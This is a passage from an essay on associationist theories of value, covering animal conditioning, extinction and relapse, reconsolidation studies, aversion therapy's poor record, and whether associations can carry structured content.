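Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, trained animals for shows, shop displays and television commercials. By the time they published *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. They also described several failures, which had much in common.

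A raccoon was rewarded with food for putting coins in a box. He learned to pick up a coin easily but had trouble letting go. He rubbed it against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it. When he had to deposit two coins, he spent minutes rubbing them together "in a most miserly fashion", and he did this more and more although it never earned him food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, and at first did so quickly. After weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins on the way, root at them and toss them in the air. One ended up taking about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and no longer earned enough to eat. Making the pigs hungrier did not help.

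Raccoons rub and wash their food, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands called the pattern "instinctive drift" and concluded that predicting or controlling a species' behaviour requires knowing its instincts and natural way of life. Marian Breland (later Bailey) recalls in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms* that some behaviour analysts thought the couple were deserting them, and that Skinner did too at first.

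An associationist could reply that the coins predicted food so reliably that the animals may have begun to treat them as food, as Pavlov would have expected. On this account, the raccoon and the pig both learned to link coins with food. That association explains why they fussed over the coins, and their species explains why the raccoon rubbed them and the pig rooted them. The raccoon may have had only a food-handling habit directed at the wrong object, rather than a value like that of Mill's miser.

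The Brelands' evidence is anecdotal. They picked their examples from a large number of cases, reported few figures, and had no comparison groups. In one of their shows, most of the chickens pecked plastic capsules off a slide as they had learned, but about a fifth dragged the capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor. Still, the pigs are a warning that trained behavior may not last, because a trainer who had stopped watching after the first few days would have recorded a complete success.

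### Snakes and flowers

Monkeys can learn a fear by watching another monkey. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys would learn any fear that another monkey displayed. They filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a large toy one, then edited the tapes so that the monkeys seemed to show terror of toy snakes in one version and the same terror of artificial flowers in the other.

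The viewers were 22 laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a snake or a flower. Each group watched its own version in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Before and after the sessions, Cook and Mineka timed how long each monkey took to reach over the object for food and counted signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. After watching the snake tapes, monkeys hesitated at toy snakes and showed distress, while those that had watched the flower tapes reached over the flowers as quickly as before.

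A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Each monkey saw a terrified reaction to one toy and a calm reaction to the other. Monkeys that saw the terrified reaction to the crocodile learned to fear it, but no group learned to fear the rabbit. Monkeys that saw the terrified reaction to the rabbit did not learn to fear the crocodile either, so seeing a frightened monkey does not by itself bring out a fear of reptiles.

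In a related experiment, monkeys learned to use the flowers as a signal for reward about as fast as they learned to use the snakes, so the flowers were not too dull to learn about. In another experiment, 13 monkeys watched tapes that showed terror of flowers and calm near snakes. Two of them then showed signs of fearing snakes, the opposite of the lesson on the tapes, though with two animals this could be chance.

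These are small experiments, and failing to find a fear of flowers doesn't prove that no experience could produce one. Cook and Mineka showed the monkeys another animal's fear but did not hurt the monkeys themselves near flowers, and they tested them only two to five days after the last tape. They favour an evolutionary explanation, preparedness, which holds that primates inherit a readiness to fear things that threatened their ancestors. But they admit that there is little direct evidence that crocodiles ever preyed on rhesus monkeys, and that they don't know which features a monkey that has never seen a snake uses to recognise one.

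The evidence from people is weaker. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* describes experiments since the 1970s in which participants got electric shocks paired with pictures of snakes and spiders, or of flowers and mushrooms. Several found that participants' skin reacted more strongly to the animals and that the reaction took longer to extinguish, but *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* reports that support for preparedness in people varies. Adults have also heard about snakes all their lives, which could contribute to the difference. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* reports that people with more experience of snakes fear them less, and that people who have been bitten score lower on fear than people who have not. It suggests that harmless early contact may protect people against the fear, but the pattern could also arise because people who are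 terrified of snakes seldom take up handling them.

### Which feature acquires the value

Even if a learner could link anything with anything, a controller would face another difficulty. Every experience has many features, and the pairing does not determine which of them acquires the value. Philosophers call this the problem of coextensive properties, meaning properties that always occur together.

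When the girl admits to breaking the cup and her mother praises her, she could come to value telling the truth, her mother's presence, or praise. At home, she might behave in much the same way whichever she valued. In two other situations, her behavior would depend on which it was.

| What she has come to value | A stranger asks who knocked over his bicycle; her mother is away | Her mother asks if she likes an ugly scarf |
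| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the truth | She owns up | She says no |
| Her mother's presence | She has no reason to own up | She says whatever keeps her mother near |
| Being praised | She owns up if the stranger looks likely to praise her | She says yes |

Her parents can separate some of these features by varying the lessons. If her mother is often there without praising her, her mother's presence becomes a poor predictor of praise. Other features resist this. Her parents can only praise the honesty they know about, so in every lesson that ends in praise she has told the truth and has also said what her parents believe to be true. More praise won't separate these two, however long it goes on. (Engineers meet a similar difficulty when they train neural networks.)

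The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two associationist proposals about which features of an experience a learner associates with its outcome. Nicholas Mackintosh suggested in 1975 that animals learn what to attend to. They attend more to a cue if it predicts important outcomes better than the other cues present, and less if it predicts them worse. If the girl is praised after confessing in the kitchen, the car and the garden, she will attend more to what she says and less to where she is. John Pearce suggested in 1987 that an animal associates the outcome with the whole configuration of cues, and responds to a new situation to the extent that it resembles the old one. The girl would then feel some of the warmth of the kitchen scene in any sufficiently similar scene.

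Mackintosh's proposal adds fairly little to the learner, only a degree of attention to each feature, which itself comes from experience. But it doesn't explain how a learner could choose between features that always occur together, since neither is the better predictor. Pearce's proposal adds more, because it needs a standard of similarity. A lie the girl tells her mother in the kitchen looks and sounds more like the original confession than a truth she tells a stranger in the street. For the warmth to spread to that truth and not to the lie, she must already count situations as alike when what she says matches what she believes.

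This seems to me the hardest part of the problem for a pure associationist. "I broke it" and "No, I haven't brushed my teeth" share no sound or gesture that praise could attach to. If both are honest, they share a relation between the learner's words and her beliefs, and she has to be able to represent that relation before praise can make it attractive. Neither proposal gives her propositions or rules of inference, so both remain associationist in that sense. But both assume features or similarities that the pairings don't supply. Critics such as Fodor and Gallistel think that adding mechanisms to simple association gives up its main attraction, its economy, while defenders call these additions refinements.

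Chomsky's 1959 review criticised Skinner's use of "stimulus" on much the same grounds as his use of "reinforcer". Skinner held that a remark about a painting is a response controlled by some property of the painting, so someone who says "Dutch" is responding to whatever makes it look Dutch. Chomsky pointed out that the same person might instead have said that the picture hung too low or clashed with the wallpaper, or mentioned a holiday, and Skinner would then have named a different property as the stimulus. If a psychologist can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, the claim that stimuli control responses can't be used to predict the response. Someone could likewise "explain" the girl's conduct whatever she does, by saying that praise attached to honesty if she owns up to the stranger, and to her mother's presence if she doesn't.

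A behaviourist can reply that experiments identify the stimulus independently. Garcia and Koelling presented the taste and the light separately, found which one the rats avoided, and could have used the result to predict what the same rats would do with sweet food. I think this is a good reply for a rat at a drinking spout, where the experimenter has built in a few features and can remove them one at a time. It is much weaker for a painting or a confession, because nobody can list in advance all the features a person might respond to.

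### What twin studies measure

Learners of the same species differ too. Gallistel argues that the smooth learning curves in textbooks come from averaging over animals that each learn rather suddenly but start at different times. Most of the evidence on individual differences in human values comes from studies of twins.

Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins on average half of those that vary between people. As *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations to be morally principled* explains, researchers use this to divide the differences between people into three shares: genes (A), the shared environment that makes twins alike (C), and everything else, including errors of measurement (E). In the simplest version,

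A = 2(r₁ − r₂), C = 2r₂ − r₁, E = 1 − r₁

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. If identical twins' scores for honesty correlated at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3, genes would account for 40 per cent of the differences, shared environment for 10 and the rest for 50.

*The winding roads to adulthood* applied a model of this kind to traits and outcomes in young adults. Genes accounted for 34 per cent of the differences between people on average, ranging from 12 to 60 per cent. For concern about the environment, which is close to a value, the figure was 53 per cent, leaving 47 per cent for error and both kinds of environment. According to *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, the shared environment usually accounts for a modest part of the differences between adults.

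The environment parents provide influences some attitudes more than others. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* compared two political attitudes, roughly a preference for obedience and convention and a preference for some groups to dominate others. Parents passed on the preference for obedience and convention partly through the environment they provided. That environment had a negligible influence on the preference for group dominance, for which experiences particular to each person mattered more.

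Genes seem to affect values partly through temperament. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, used a score that adds up many genetic variants linked to neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and low mood. The score was related to a range of values, in a pattern that fitted Shalom Schwartz's model. That model arranges values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides.

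The 47 per cent of variation in concern for the environment that genes do not explain is not a limit on how much a controller could change that concern. Heritability, the share that genes do explain, describes differences between people under the upbringings they actually had. Suppose genes contribute 4 units of variance in honesty and everything else contributes 6, so that heritability is 40 per cent. If all families adopt the same upbringing and the 6 units fall to 1, heritability rises to 80 per cent, although the genes have the same effects as before. A controller who then changed that upbringing for everyone could make the population less honest without altering heritability. Low heritability also does not mean that a trait is easy to change. For example, people differ in how many fingers they have largely because of accidents, but no upbringing can make a person grow an extra finger.

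Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about happiness in *Worldwide Well-Being*. Twin studies within one country leave out the differences between countries' averages, so their results may not hold for the world. A controller could raise a child in ways well outside the range found in any one country. Some genetic effects also work through experience. A bold child may seek out bold friends and pick up their values. The result can appear as a genetic effect in a twin study, but a controller who chose the child's friends would prevent it.

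### What a controller would have to know

So the girl's parents could not plan how to make her honest from a list of rewards alone. They would need to know what she has already learned, since an established predictor can block learning about a new one, and which punishments she connects with which acts. A scolding might make her wary of lying, or only of the parent who scolds. They would also need to know whether she can yet tell a lie from a mistake, and how her temperament will incline her to behave after a year of lessons.

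Teachers could find out some of what a learner values by testing her, but the most important test is difficult to run. To learn whether she values telling the truth or being seen to tell it, they have to test her when she wrongly thinks nobody will find out whether she lied. If they then praise or punish her for what she did, she learns that they can find out even when she thinks they can't, so they will learn less from the next test.

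## What happens to an old value when a new association is formed

Suppose the girl has just started at the school where classmates jeer at anyone who tells a teacher the truth. If her liking for honesty is an association, the jeering should be able to change it, but her parents' arguments should not, just as learning about the poison did not make lutefisk smell any better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an associative structure partly as one that only extinction and counterconditioning can alter.

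Locke gave the example of a mother whose child has died. He thought reasoning could not console her, and that she would have to wait until disuse had separated the thought of the child from the joy she had lost. He thought this was why time cures some feelings that reason can't.

Because the criterion is a definition, no experiment can refute it. If an argument cured somebody's nausea, a defender could say that the nausea was never an association. But experiments can show which likings and fears behave as the definition requires. In *The Elimination of Children's Fears* (1924), the American psychologist Mary Cover Jones described Jean, a four-year-old who was afraid of a rabbit. For a week, an adult talked with her about rabbits for ten minutes a day, using pictures, toys and stories. Jean began to ask where the rabbit was, and once claimed to have stroked it. When the rabbit came back, she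 was about as frightened as before. This is limited evidence about arguments, because it concerns one child who mostly heard stories and looked at pictures and toys. Jones also found that disuse did not reliably remove fears, since children could still be afraid of something they had not seen for weeks or months.

### Two ways down from 0.83

In the earlier example of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a tone reached a strength of 0.83 after five pairings with food. In extinction, no food follows the tone, so λ is 0 and each trial removes 30 per cent of the remaining strength. In counterconditioning, the tone is followed by something as bad as the food was good, so λ is −1.

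| Trial | V under extinction | V under counterconditioning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.29 | −0.37 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.56 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −0.69 |

Counterconditioning works faster because its errors are larger. The first error is −1.83, compared with −0.83 in extinction. In both procedures, V is all the learner stores about the tone. Once V reaches zero, the animal should respond to the tone as if it had never heard it, with no old value left to return.

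Setting λ to −1 assumes that the animal keeps good and bad on a single scale. It might instead have separate links from the tone to food and to shock. The food link would then fall to 0.58 and then 0.41, while the shock link rose to 0.30 and then 0.51. Subtracting the shock link from the food link gives the same values as before, 0.28 and −0.10. So an experimenter who measures only how much the animal likes the tone overall can't tell whether it has a single faint dislike or both a moderate liking and a slightly stronger dislike.

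### Responses that come back

The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts that extinction erases the link. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this prediction the model's main weakness and reports wide agreement that it is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from rats that first learned to fear a tone because a shock followed it. In *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, Bouton (2002) reviewed the ways such a fear can return after extinction.

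One is renewal. An experimenter pairs the tone with shock in one chamber and extinguishes the fear in a second. When the rat goes back to the first chamber, the fear returns. In one experiment, the rats had eight pairings followed by 84 extinction trials. They had stopped showing fear after about 20 of those trials, yet it came back in the original chamber. In another experiment, renewal was no weaker after 100 extinction trials than after 20.

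Pavlov discovered spontaneous recovery, in which the response returns simply because time has passed. In Bouton's laboratory, the response on the first test after a delay could be as strong as at the end of the original training. This conflicts with Locke's expectation that time would help. In reinstatement, a few shocks without the tone are enough to make the rat fear the tone again, usually when it receives them in the chamber where the experimenter later tests it.

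An extinguished response can also be relearned unusually quickly. Rabbits that had learned to blink at a signal and then stopped blinking at it relearned the response faster than rabbits new to the signal learned it. After many extinction trials, however, relearning can be slower than the first learning. Bouton explains the fast cases by suggesting that the first new pairing reminds the animal of the earlier series of pairings. He imagines a boy whose schoolmates repeatedly teased him. After therapy and a change of school, the boy is at ease until a new friend makes one mild joke and all his fear returns.

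Counterconditioning has often left the old response in place too. In Bouton's experiments, rats that had learned to fear a tone then learned that it brought food. Their fear returned when they went back to the chamber where they had learned it, and in another experiment it returned after 28 days without further training. Similarly, rats that had connected the tone first with food and later with shock responded to it as a sign of food again in the original chamber. The girl's experiences came in this second order, with the hugs before the jeering, so a visit to her old kitchen might revive the value that the new school seemed to have destroyed.

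Human studies show the same pattern less strongly. Students who were afraid of spiders had one session of gradual contact with a tarantula, either indoors or on a patio. When they met the spider again a week later, about 30 per cent of the distress they had lost returned in the other place, and about 7.5 per cent in the same place. Social drinkers who repeatedly saw and smelled beer without drinking any came to salivate less and feel less urge to drink. In a different room, between 69 and 92 per cent of the lost salivation and urge returned.

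In *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 242 relevant publications. Researchers most often tested people about 24 hours after extinction, which is a short interval compared with a childhood.

### A second meaning

Bouton thinks that extinction leaves the old learning in place and gives the tone a second meaning. People react differently to a shout of "Fire!" in a cinema and at a shooting range, and context likewise determines which meaning of the tone comes to the animal's mind. That context can be the room, a mood, the effects of a drug, or the period of the animal's life.

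The second meaning depends more on the surroundings than the first. If a rat learns to fear a tone in one chamber, loses the fear in a second, and then hears the tone in a third, some fear returns. The third chamber is new to the rat, so the first lesson must have carried over better than the second. Bouton describes the second lesson as a kind of exception, which the animal applies only where it learned it. Someone trying to engineer an agent's values therefore has a large advantage if the agent learns their lesson first.

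An associationist can save part of the Rescorla-Wagner account by treating the chamber as a cue. Suppose extinction takes place in a new chamber as salient as the tone. On the first trial without food, the error of −0.83 lowers each by 0.25, leaving the tone at 0.58 and the chamber at −0.25. On the second, the tone falls to 0.48 and the chamber to −0.35. They approach 0.42 and −0.42, where they cancel out and learning stops because there is no more error. The tone keeps half its strength however many trials follow, so the animal will respond to it again when moved elsewhere. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* adds that the chamber's negative strength may decay with time, which would produce spontaneous recovery. But a chamber at −0.42 should also weaken the animal's response to any other signal of food, and Bouton's laboratory mostly failed to find such an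 effect.

The old link may also weaken somewhat. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* notes that extinguished responses usually return only in part, and that extinction changes the connections between brain cells in ways that look like a reversal of the original strengthening. Myers, Ressler and Davis, in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, suggest that real unlearning depends on how soon extinction starts. In their rats, a learned fear hardly came back if extinction began ten minutes after learning, but it did come back if extinction began a day or more later. Other laboratories have found that extinguishing a fear so early works badly. Even if it works, someone who takes over an agent with years of history would be too late to use it on the associations the agent already has.

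If Bouton is right, the definition of an association needs to be revised somewhat, because extinction and counterconditioning leave the old association largely intact and form a new one that changes what the agent does and feels in a given place. A philosopher could still define associations as the states that these procedures can override and arguments can't. But then, even if values are associations, it doesn't follow that a controller could remove any given value. It might be easy to add new values of this kind and very hard to remove old ones.

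To make the second lesson spread, Bouton recommends carrying out extinction in several places, spacing out the sessions, and giving people a reminder of the treatment. In the beer study, the pencil and clipboard from the first room reduced the return of the urge in the second. When rats lost a fear in three chambers instead of one, less of it came back in a new chamber. But this worked less well if they had also acquired the fear in three chambers. The girl's parents praised her in the kitchen, the car and the garden, so the classmates would need to jeer in several places for their lesson to spread.

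### Likings after the pairings stop

Extinction weakens likings less than it weakens expectations. When a picture that used to appear with a smiling face appears several times alone, people soon stop expecting the face. But in the late 1980s, the psychologist Frank Baeyens and his colleagues reported that people still liked the picture.

Baeyens's explanation was that the picture brings the face to mind without making the viewer expect it. A photograph can please someone by reminding her of a dead friend, even though she does not expect to see him. When she sees the photograph again and he does not appear, she has no expectation to correct. But if an angry face now follows the picture, the picture begins to bring anger to mind as well. In *Acquired Affective-Evaluative Value* (1989), Baeyens and colleagues found that such new pairings changed an acquired liking.

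Simple averaging would give the same result. After the picture has been shown with ten smiling faces, each counted as +1, the average value of the faces is +1. Showing the picture alone ten times adds no faces, so the average stays at +1. Showing it with ten angry faces, each counted as −1, lowers the average to 0.

The difference is one of degree. Hofmann and colleagues' meta-analysis found smaller effects after extinction than before it. Part of that reduction could come from how people rate things, because someone who rates the same picture twice may decide that her second rating should reflect what has happened since the first. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* studied likings acquired through the outcomes of people's own actions. Over seven experiments, extinction and counterconditioning changed these likings in some cases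 and not in others, and a few of the procedures strengthened the liking they might have weakened. The researchers had designed the procedures mainly to reduce a different effect, so the experiments are not a clean test of either method.

If the girl's teachers merely ignored her when she owned up, she would learn not to expect a hug from them, but she might still like honesty as much as before.

### Peter and the rabbit

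Jones also made the first well-known attempt to countercondition a person. In *A Laboratory Study of Fear* (1924), she described Peter, who was nearly three and afraid of rabbits, white rats, fur coats, feathers and cotton wool. At first she let him play near the rabbit with children who liked it, and he improved a good deal. Then he spent two months away with scarlet fever. As he left the hospital, a large dog jumped at him and his nurse, and when Jones next saw him, his fear had returned to its old level.

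Jones then tried pairing the rabbit with food. While Peter sat in a high chair eating something he liked, an assistant brought the caged rabbit into the room, keeping it far enough away that he continued to eat. Over many sessions, the assistant brought it closer. In the end Peter stroked the rabbit and let it nibble his fingers, and Jones wrote that he had become fond of it. His fear of cotton wool, feathers and the fur coat had gone too. She warned that the method could work in reverse, since a child who sees the rabbit too close and too soon may learn to dislike the food.

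Peter came to like a rabbit he had feared, and most later experiments don't show a new liking of this kind. His case doesn't show what caused the liking, because other children were often present during the meals, and he was also spending time near the rabbit without being harmed, which is extinction. Nobody tested whether the liking lasted for years or would survive another dog jumping at him.

Wirz, Houtekamer and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods more carefully in *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans*. They gave participants mild shocks with half the pictures from one category, either animals or tools. Then 24 people could win 50 cents at a time by responding quickly to new pictures from that category, while another 24 saw such pictures with neither shocks nor money. Immediately afterwards, the people who could win money rated that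 category at 7.5 on average, against 5.4 for the category never paired with shocks. The other group rated the two categories about equally.

The next day, the pupils of people who had only had extinction again widened more at the category once paired with shocks, but those of people who had won money did not. Counterconditioning therefore seems to have protected people from relapse for a day, unlike in Bouton's rats. But this comparison had usable data from only 30 participants, and the researchers used one-sided tests within each group, which make it easier to reach significance. Pupils also widen when people expect money, and everyone knew there was none to win on the second day. Skin conductance, another common measure of fear, showed no difference between the groups. Wirz and colleagues also gave everyone three shocks without warning to see whether the fear would return, but it returned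 in neither group, so the comparison was uninformative.

The new liking weakened overnight. The rating of the once-threatening category fell from 7.5 to 6.3 and was no longer reliably higher than the other category's. People who had won money remembered the pictures from the shock phase better than people who had only gone through extinction, so whatever the money did to their fear, it did not erase their memory of acquiring it.

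### Changing the memory itself

If new learning normally leaves the old memory intact, a controller who wants to replace a value has to change the old memory itself. According to one theory, recalling a memory makes it unstable for some hours, and the brain has to store it again, a process neuroscientists call reconsolidation. New information that arrives in that period might become part of the old memory. In 2009, Marie Monfils and colleagues tested this in rats. They played the feared tone once as a reminder and started extinction an hour later, and much less fear returned than after ordinary extinction.

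A year later, *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation*, by Daniela Schiller and colleagues in *Nature*, reported the same effect in people. Participants learned to connect a neutral picture with shocks to the wrist. On the second day, one group got a reminder ten minutes before extinction, another got it six hours before, and a third got none. On the third day, only the ten-minute group showed no return of fear. If this were right, extinction ten minutes after a reminder would remove a fear rather than cover it up, without drugs.

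McIntosh and Chambers (2020) describe in *The three R's of scientific integrity* how a group in Leuven then tried to repeat the experiment with nearly three times as many people. The published exclusion rules would have removed about three quarters of the first 35 participants, whereas Schiller's paper had reported excluding 8 per cent. Schiller eventually explained that her team had dropped about half of everyone enrolled, through judgement calls after the first or second day, and had not reported it. Her team could not state rules that fully reproduced those decisions, so the Leuven group settled for eleven conditions that matched 93 per cent of them. The group tested 246 people to get the sample it needed, and found that the reminder made no difference.

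Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020), in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, reanalysed the original data. In the first experiment, the reminder had an advantage only with the exclusions that Schiller's team had made by judgement. Under any consistent exclusion rule, fear returned to a very similar degree with and without the reminder. The reanalysis did not reproduce the second experiment's published result either. McIntosh and Chambers concluded that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence, though other studies of the method have had mixed results. *Are fear memories erasable?* describes two studies in which a reminder before extinction did not stop a learned fear of spider pictures from returning.

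Drug studies have not settled the matter. Some found that propranolol, which blocks some effects of adrenaline, weakens a fear if taken around the time people recall that fear. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) could not replicate such a result from their own laboratory.

Another approach is to change what the old signal brings so slowly that the learner never notices a new situation. In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, some rats heard the tone with weaker and weaker shocks before the shocks stopped. Less of their fear came back after a later shock than in rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly. The experiment was based on the idea that a large surprise makes the animal infer that circumstances have changed and start a new memory, while a small surprise makes it correct the existing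 one. If so, the largest errors, which change the old value most under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, may leave it untouched. *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal* was inconclusive in people, because the participants who had gradual extinction were still afraid at the end of it. If the rat result holds up, someone who wanted to replace the girl's honesty would do better to let her parents' warmth fade over years than to arrange a term of jeering.

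### The mice whose memory changed sides

The most direct evidence that an old memory can take on the opposite valence comes from mice. In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, Roger Redondo, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues (2014) used a genetic method to tag the brain cells that were active while a male mouse had an experience. Some mice got shocks in a chamber, while others spent time there with a female. The experimenters could later make the tagged cells fire by shining blue light on them. Mice with a tagged shock memory avoided the part of a box where the light came on, and mice with a tagged pleasant memory sought it out.

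Redondo and colleagues then gave each mouse the opposite experience while the light kept the old memory active. Mice with a shock memory now met a female, and mice with a pleasant memory now got shocks. When the tagged cells were in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps store where things happened, mice that had avoided the light now approached it, and vice versa. When the tagged cells were in the basolateral amygdala, which is closely involved in fear and reward, the mice did not reverse their preference.

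One explanation, from *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, is that the amygdala has separate populations of cells for bad and good experiences, which can't readily swap roles, while the dentate gyrus cells that represent a place can become linked to either population. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* proposes a test of a related idea, predicting that repeatedly activating fear cells in the amygdala should reduce fear in every place, whereas repeatedly activating cells in the hippocampus should reduce it in only one.

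The experimenters changed what the mouse felt about a place without turning badness itself into goodness. That counts as value replacement here, since a value is a value of something. But they had to use light inside the brain to keep the old memory active, which a controller who only arranges experiences can't do. The experiment also doesn't show that the old valence would not have returned within a month or after another shock.

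### Aversion therapy

Clinics have tried, on a far larger scale, to change what people want. From 1935, the Shadel Sanatorium in Seattle gave alcoholics a drug that causes vomiting and had them smell and taste whisky just as the nausea began. Frederick Lemere and Walter Voegtlin, doctors at the sanatorium, reported on more than 4,000 patients in *An Evaluation of the Aversion Treatment of Alcoholism* (1950). About 60 per cent had not drunk for at least a year after treatment, 51 per cent for at least two years, 38 per cent for at least five and 23 per cent for at least ten.

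These are impressive figures for alcoholism, but there was no comparison group, and the patients could afford a private hospital, mostly wanted to stop, and came back for further sessions. Cannon, Baker and Wehl (1981) added either nausea or electric shocks to the ordinary hospital programme for some of their 20 patients. Only nausea produced a real distaste for alcohol, as Garcia's results with rats would suggest, yet after a year the groups no longer differed reliably in how much they drank. Medicare, the American public health insurer, came to accept nausea treatment as part of a wider programme but refused to pay for shock treatment.

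A distaste for whisky may also leave the more important value unchanged. Many people drink to feel less anxious, and one who now retches at the smell of whisky still wants that relief. He can look for it in vodka, or extinguish the aversion himself by drinking whisky until the nausea wears off.

Aversion therapy has a much worse record with homosexuality. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychiatrists and psychologists in several countries gave gay men shocks or nausea-inducing drugs while they looked at pictures of men. Some patients came under pressure from courts, and in England sex between men was a crime until 1967. That year, Malcolm MacCulloch and Philip Feldman reported in the *British Medical Journal* that nearly 60 per cent of 43 patients had improved a year after treatment. They had no untreated group and relied largely on what the patients told them, which is poor evidence because the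 patients had strong reasons to say they had changed. Nathaniel McConaghy, who had used such treatments in Australia, later concluded that they did not alter sexual orientation, though they might reduce some men's urges.

In 2009, a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed research since 1960 on treatments meant to change sexual orientation. It found that lasting change was uncommon and that the treatments carried a risk of harm. In some of the early experiments, men had become less aroused by men without becoming more aroused by women, and some had lost sexual interest generally. The Royal College of Psychiatrists said in 2014 that there was no sound evidence that sexual orientation can be changed. Many of the 29 former British patients interviewed for a 2004 oral history described lasting distress.

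Neither record proves that new associations can't replace a learned value. People probably don't acquire their sexual orientation through pairings, so there may have been no old association to break. And every drink rewards an alcoholic again. But the people who gave these treatments controlled strong punishments, often for weeks. If a controller could install any value at all, we would expect far better results.

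### Replacing, suppressing and competing

Suppose the girl lies to her teachers by the end of term. If the jeering has replaced her liking for honesty, she no longer feels warm about it in any setting, and her parents would have to rebuild that liking from nothing. If the jeering has suppressed the liking, she still feels warm at the thought of owning up and keeps quiet only to avoid ridicule, so she will tell a teacher the truth as soon as her classmates can't hear. If the jeering has created a competing association, she winces at the thought of owning up even in an empty classroom, because she now associates the room with being jeered at, but at her grandmother's table she feels much the same warmth as before.

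All three look alike to an observer who sees her only in class. Taking her somewhere else, waiting a year, or letting someone hug her once for a confession could reveal that the old liking is still there. No such test can prove that the liking is gone, because the right reminder may be one that nobody has tried. In animal research on reconsolidation, for example, certain drugs seemed to delete a fear when given just after the animal recalled it. But Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* that the fear came back in some of these experiments when researchers gave the animals the same drug again before the test.

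## How a value with content is acquired and revised

The girl's parents tried to give her more than a liking for honesty. They also gave her a reason to be honest when they told her that people can't make plans with someone whose word is unreliable. That reason can only support something with the right kind of content, such as the thought that she ought not to deceive people. An associationist has to explain how such a thought could come from associations, or how people manage without it.

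### The pair and the thought

Immanuel Kant raised the difficulty in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Someone who has often felt pressure when lifting things will, by association, expect to feel it the next time he lifts something. Kant pointed out that this expectation is not yet the judgement that the thing is heavy. The association only connects two of the person's own experiences, whereas the judgement is about the thing and could be true even if nobody ever lifted it.

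The problem of predication mentioned earlier, which Fodor also pressed, applies to values too. If the idea of honesty reliably brings the idea of goodness to the girl's mind, she has the pair honesty/good. But she could have this pair because she thinks that honesty is good, that honesty is not good, or that good people are seldom honest.

An associationist could answer that valuing something doesn't require a judgement. If the thought of honesty is pleasant enough, the girl will be honest whatever else she thinks. This answer works fairly well for liquorice, and perhaps for honesty, but not for values whose objects have several parts. Suppose Max has lied to Audrey, and the girl wants Audrey to forgive him. She does not want Max to forgive Audrey, who has done nothing wrong. Wanting Audrey to forgive Max and wanting Max to forgive Audrey both involve the ideas of Audrey, Max and forgiving,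 so a pleasant feeling attached to all three would fit either desire. But only the first desire gives her a reason to talk to Audrey.

Storing the ideas in a fixed order would not help much. "Audrey forgave Max" and "Max got Audrey's forgiveness" name the two people in opposite orders but describe the same event.

In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn drew attention to a related pattern, systematicity. Anyone who can think that Audrey forgave Max can also think that Max forgave Audrey. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) explain why we would expect this if thoughts have parts. A mind that stores the first thought as F(a, m) already has the parts it needs for F(m, a). It can also replace a with "someone" and conclude that someone forgave Max, and the same rule works for any name. A mind that stored each thought whole, like a sentence in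 a phrase book, could easily have one of the two thoughts and lack the other, but nobody seems to have met a person like that.

Systematicity makes it hard to teach a value in isolation. Parents who teach a child that she should not deceive her mother also enable her to think that her mother should not deceive her.

### Can associations supply the structure?

Some philosophers, such as Jesse Prinz and Andy Clark, hold that concepts mostly don't combine as systematically as Fodor claimed. They may be right about a lot of everyday thinking, but one desire about Audrey and Max is enough to create the problem. Rescorla argued that conditioned animals can represent a combination of stimuli as a structured whole and associate that whole with something else. If so, conditioning involves more structure than Locke imagined, but Rescorla's critics doubt that association alone could have produced that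 structure.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, proposed giving each idea a role. Suppose a network represents Audrey by the numbers (1, 0) and Max by (0, 1). Adding them gives (1, 1), whoever forgives whom. But if the network also represents the roles of forgiver and forgiven, it can multiply each person by a role and add up the results. The desire that Audrey forgive Max then looks like this:

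| | Forgiver | Forgiven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audrey | 1 | 0 |
| Max | 0 | 1 |

The opposite desire has the ones and zeros swapped, so the network represents the two desires differently. But Smolensky had to design the roles himself. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he accepted that it takes considerable ingenuity to make networks do what symbolic systems do almost automatically.

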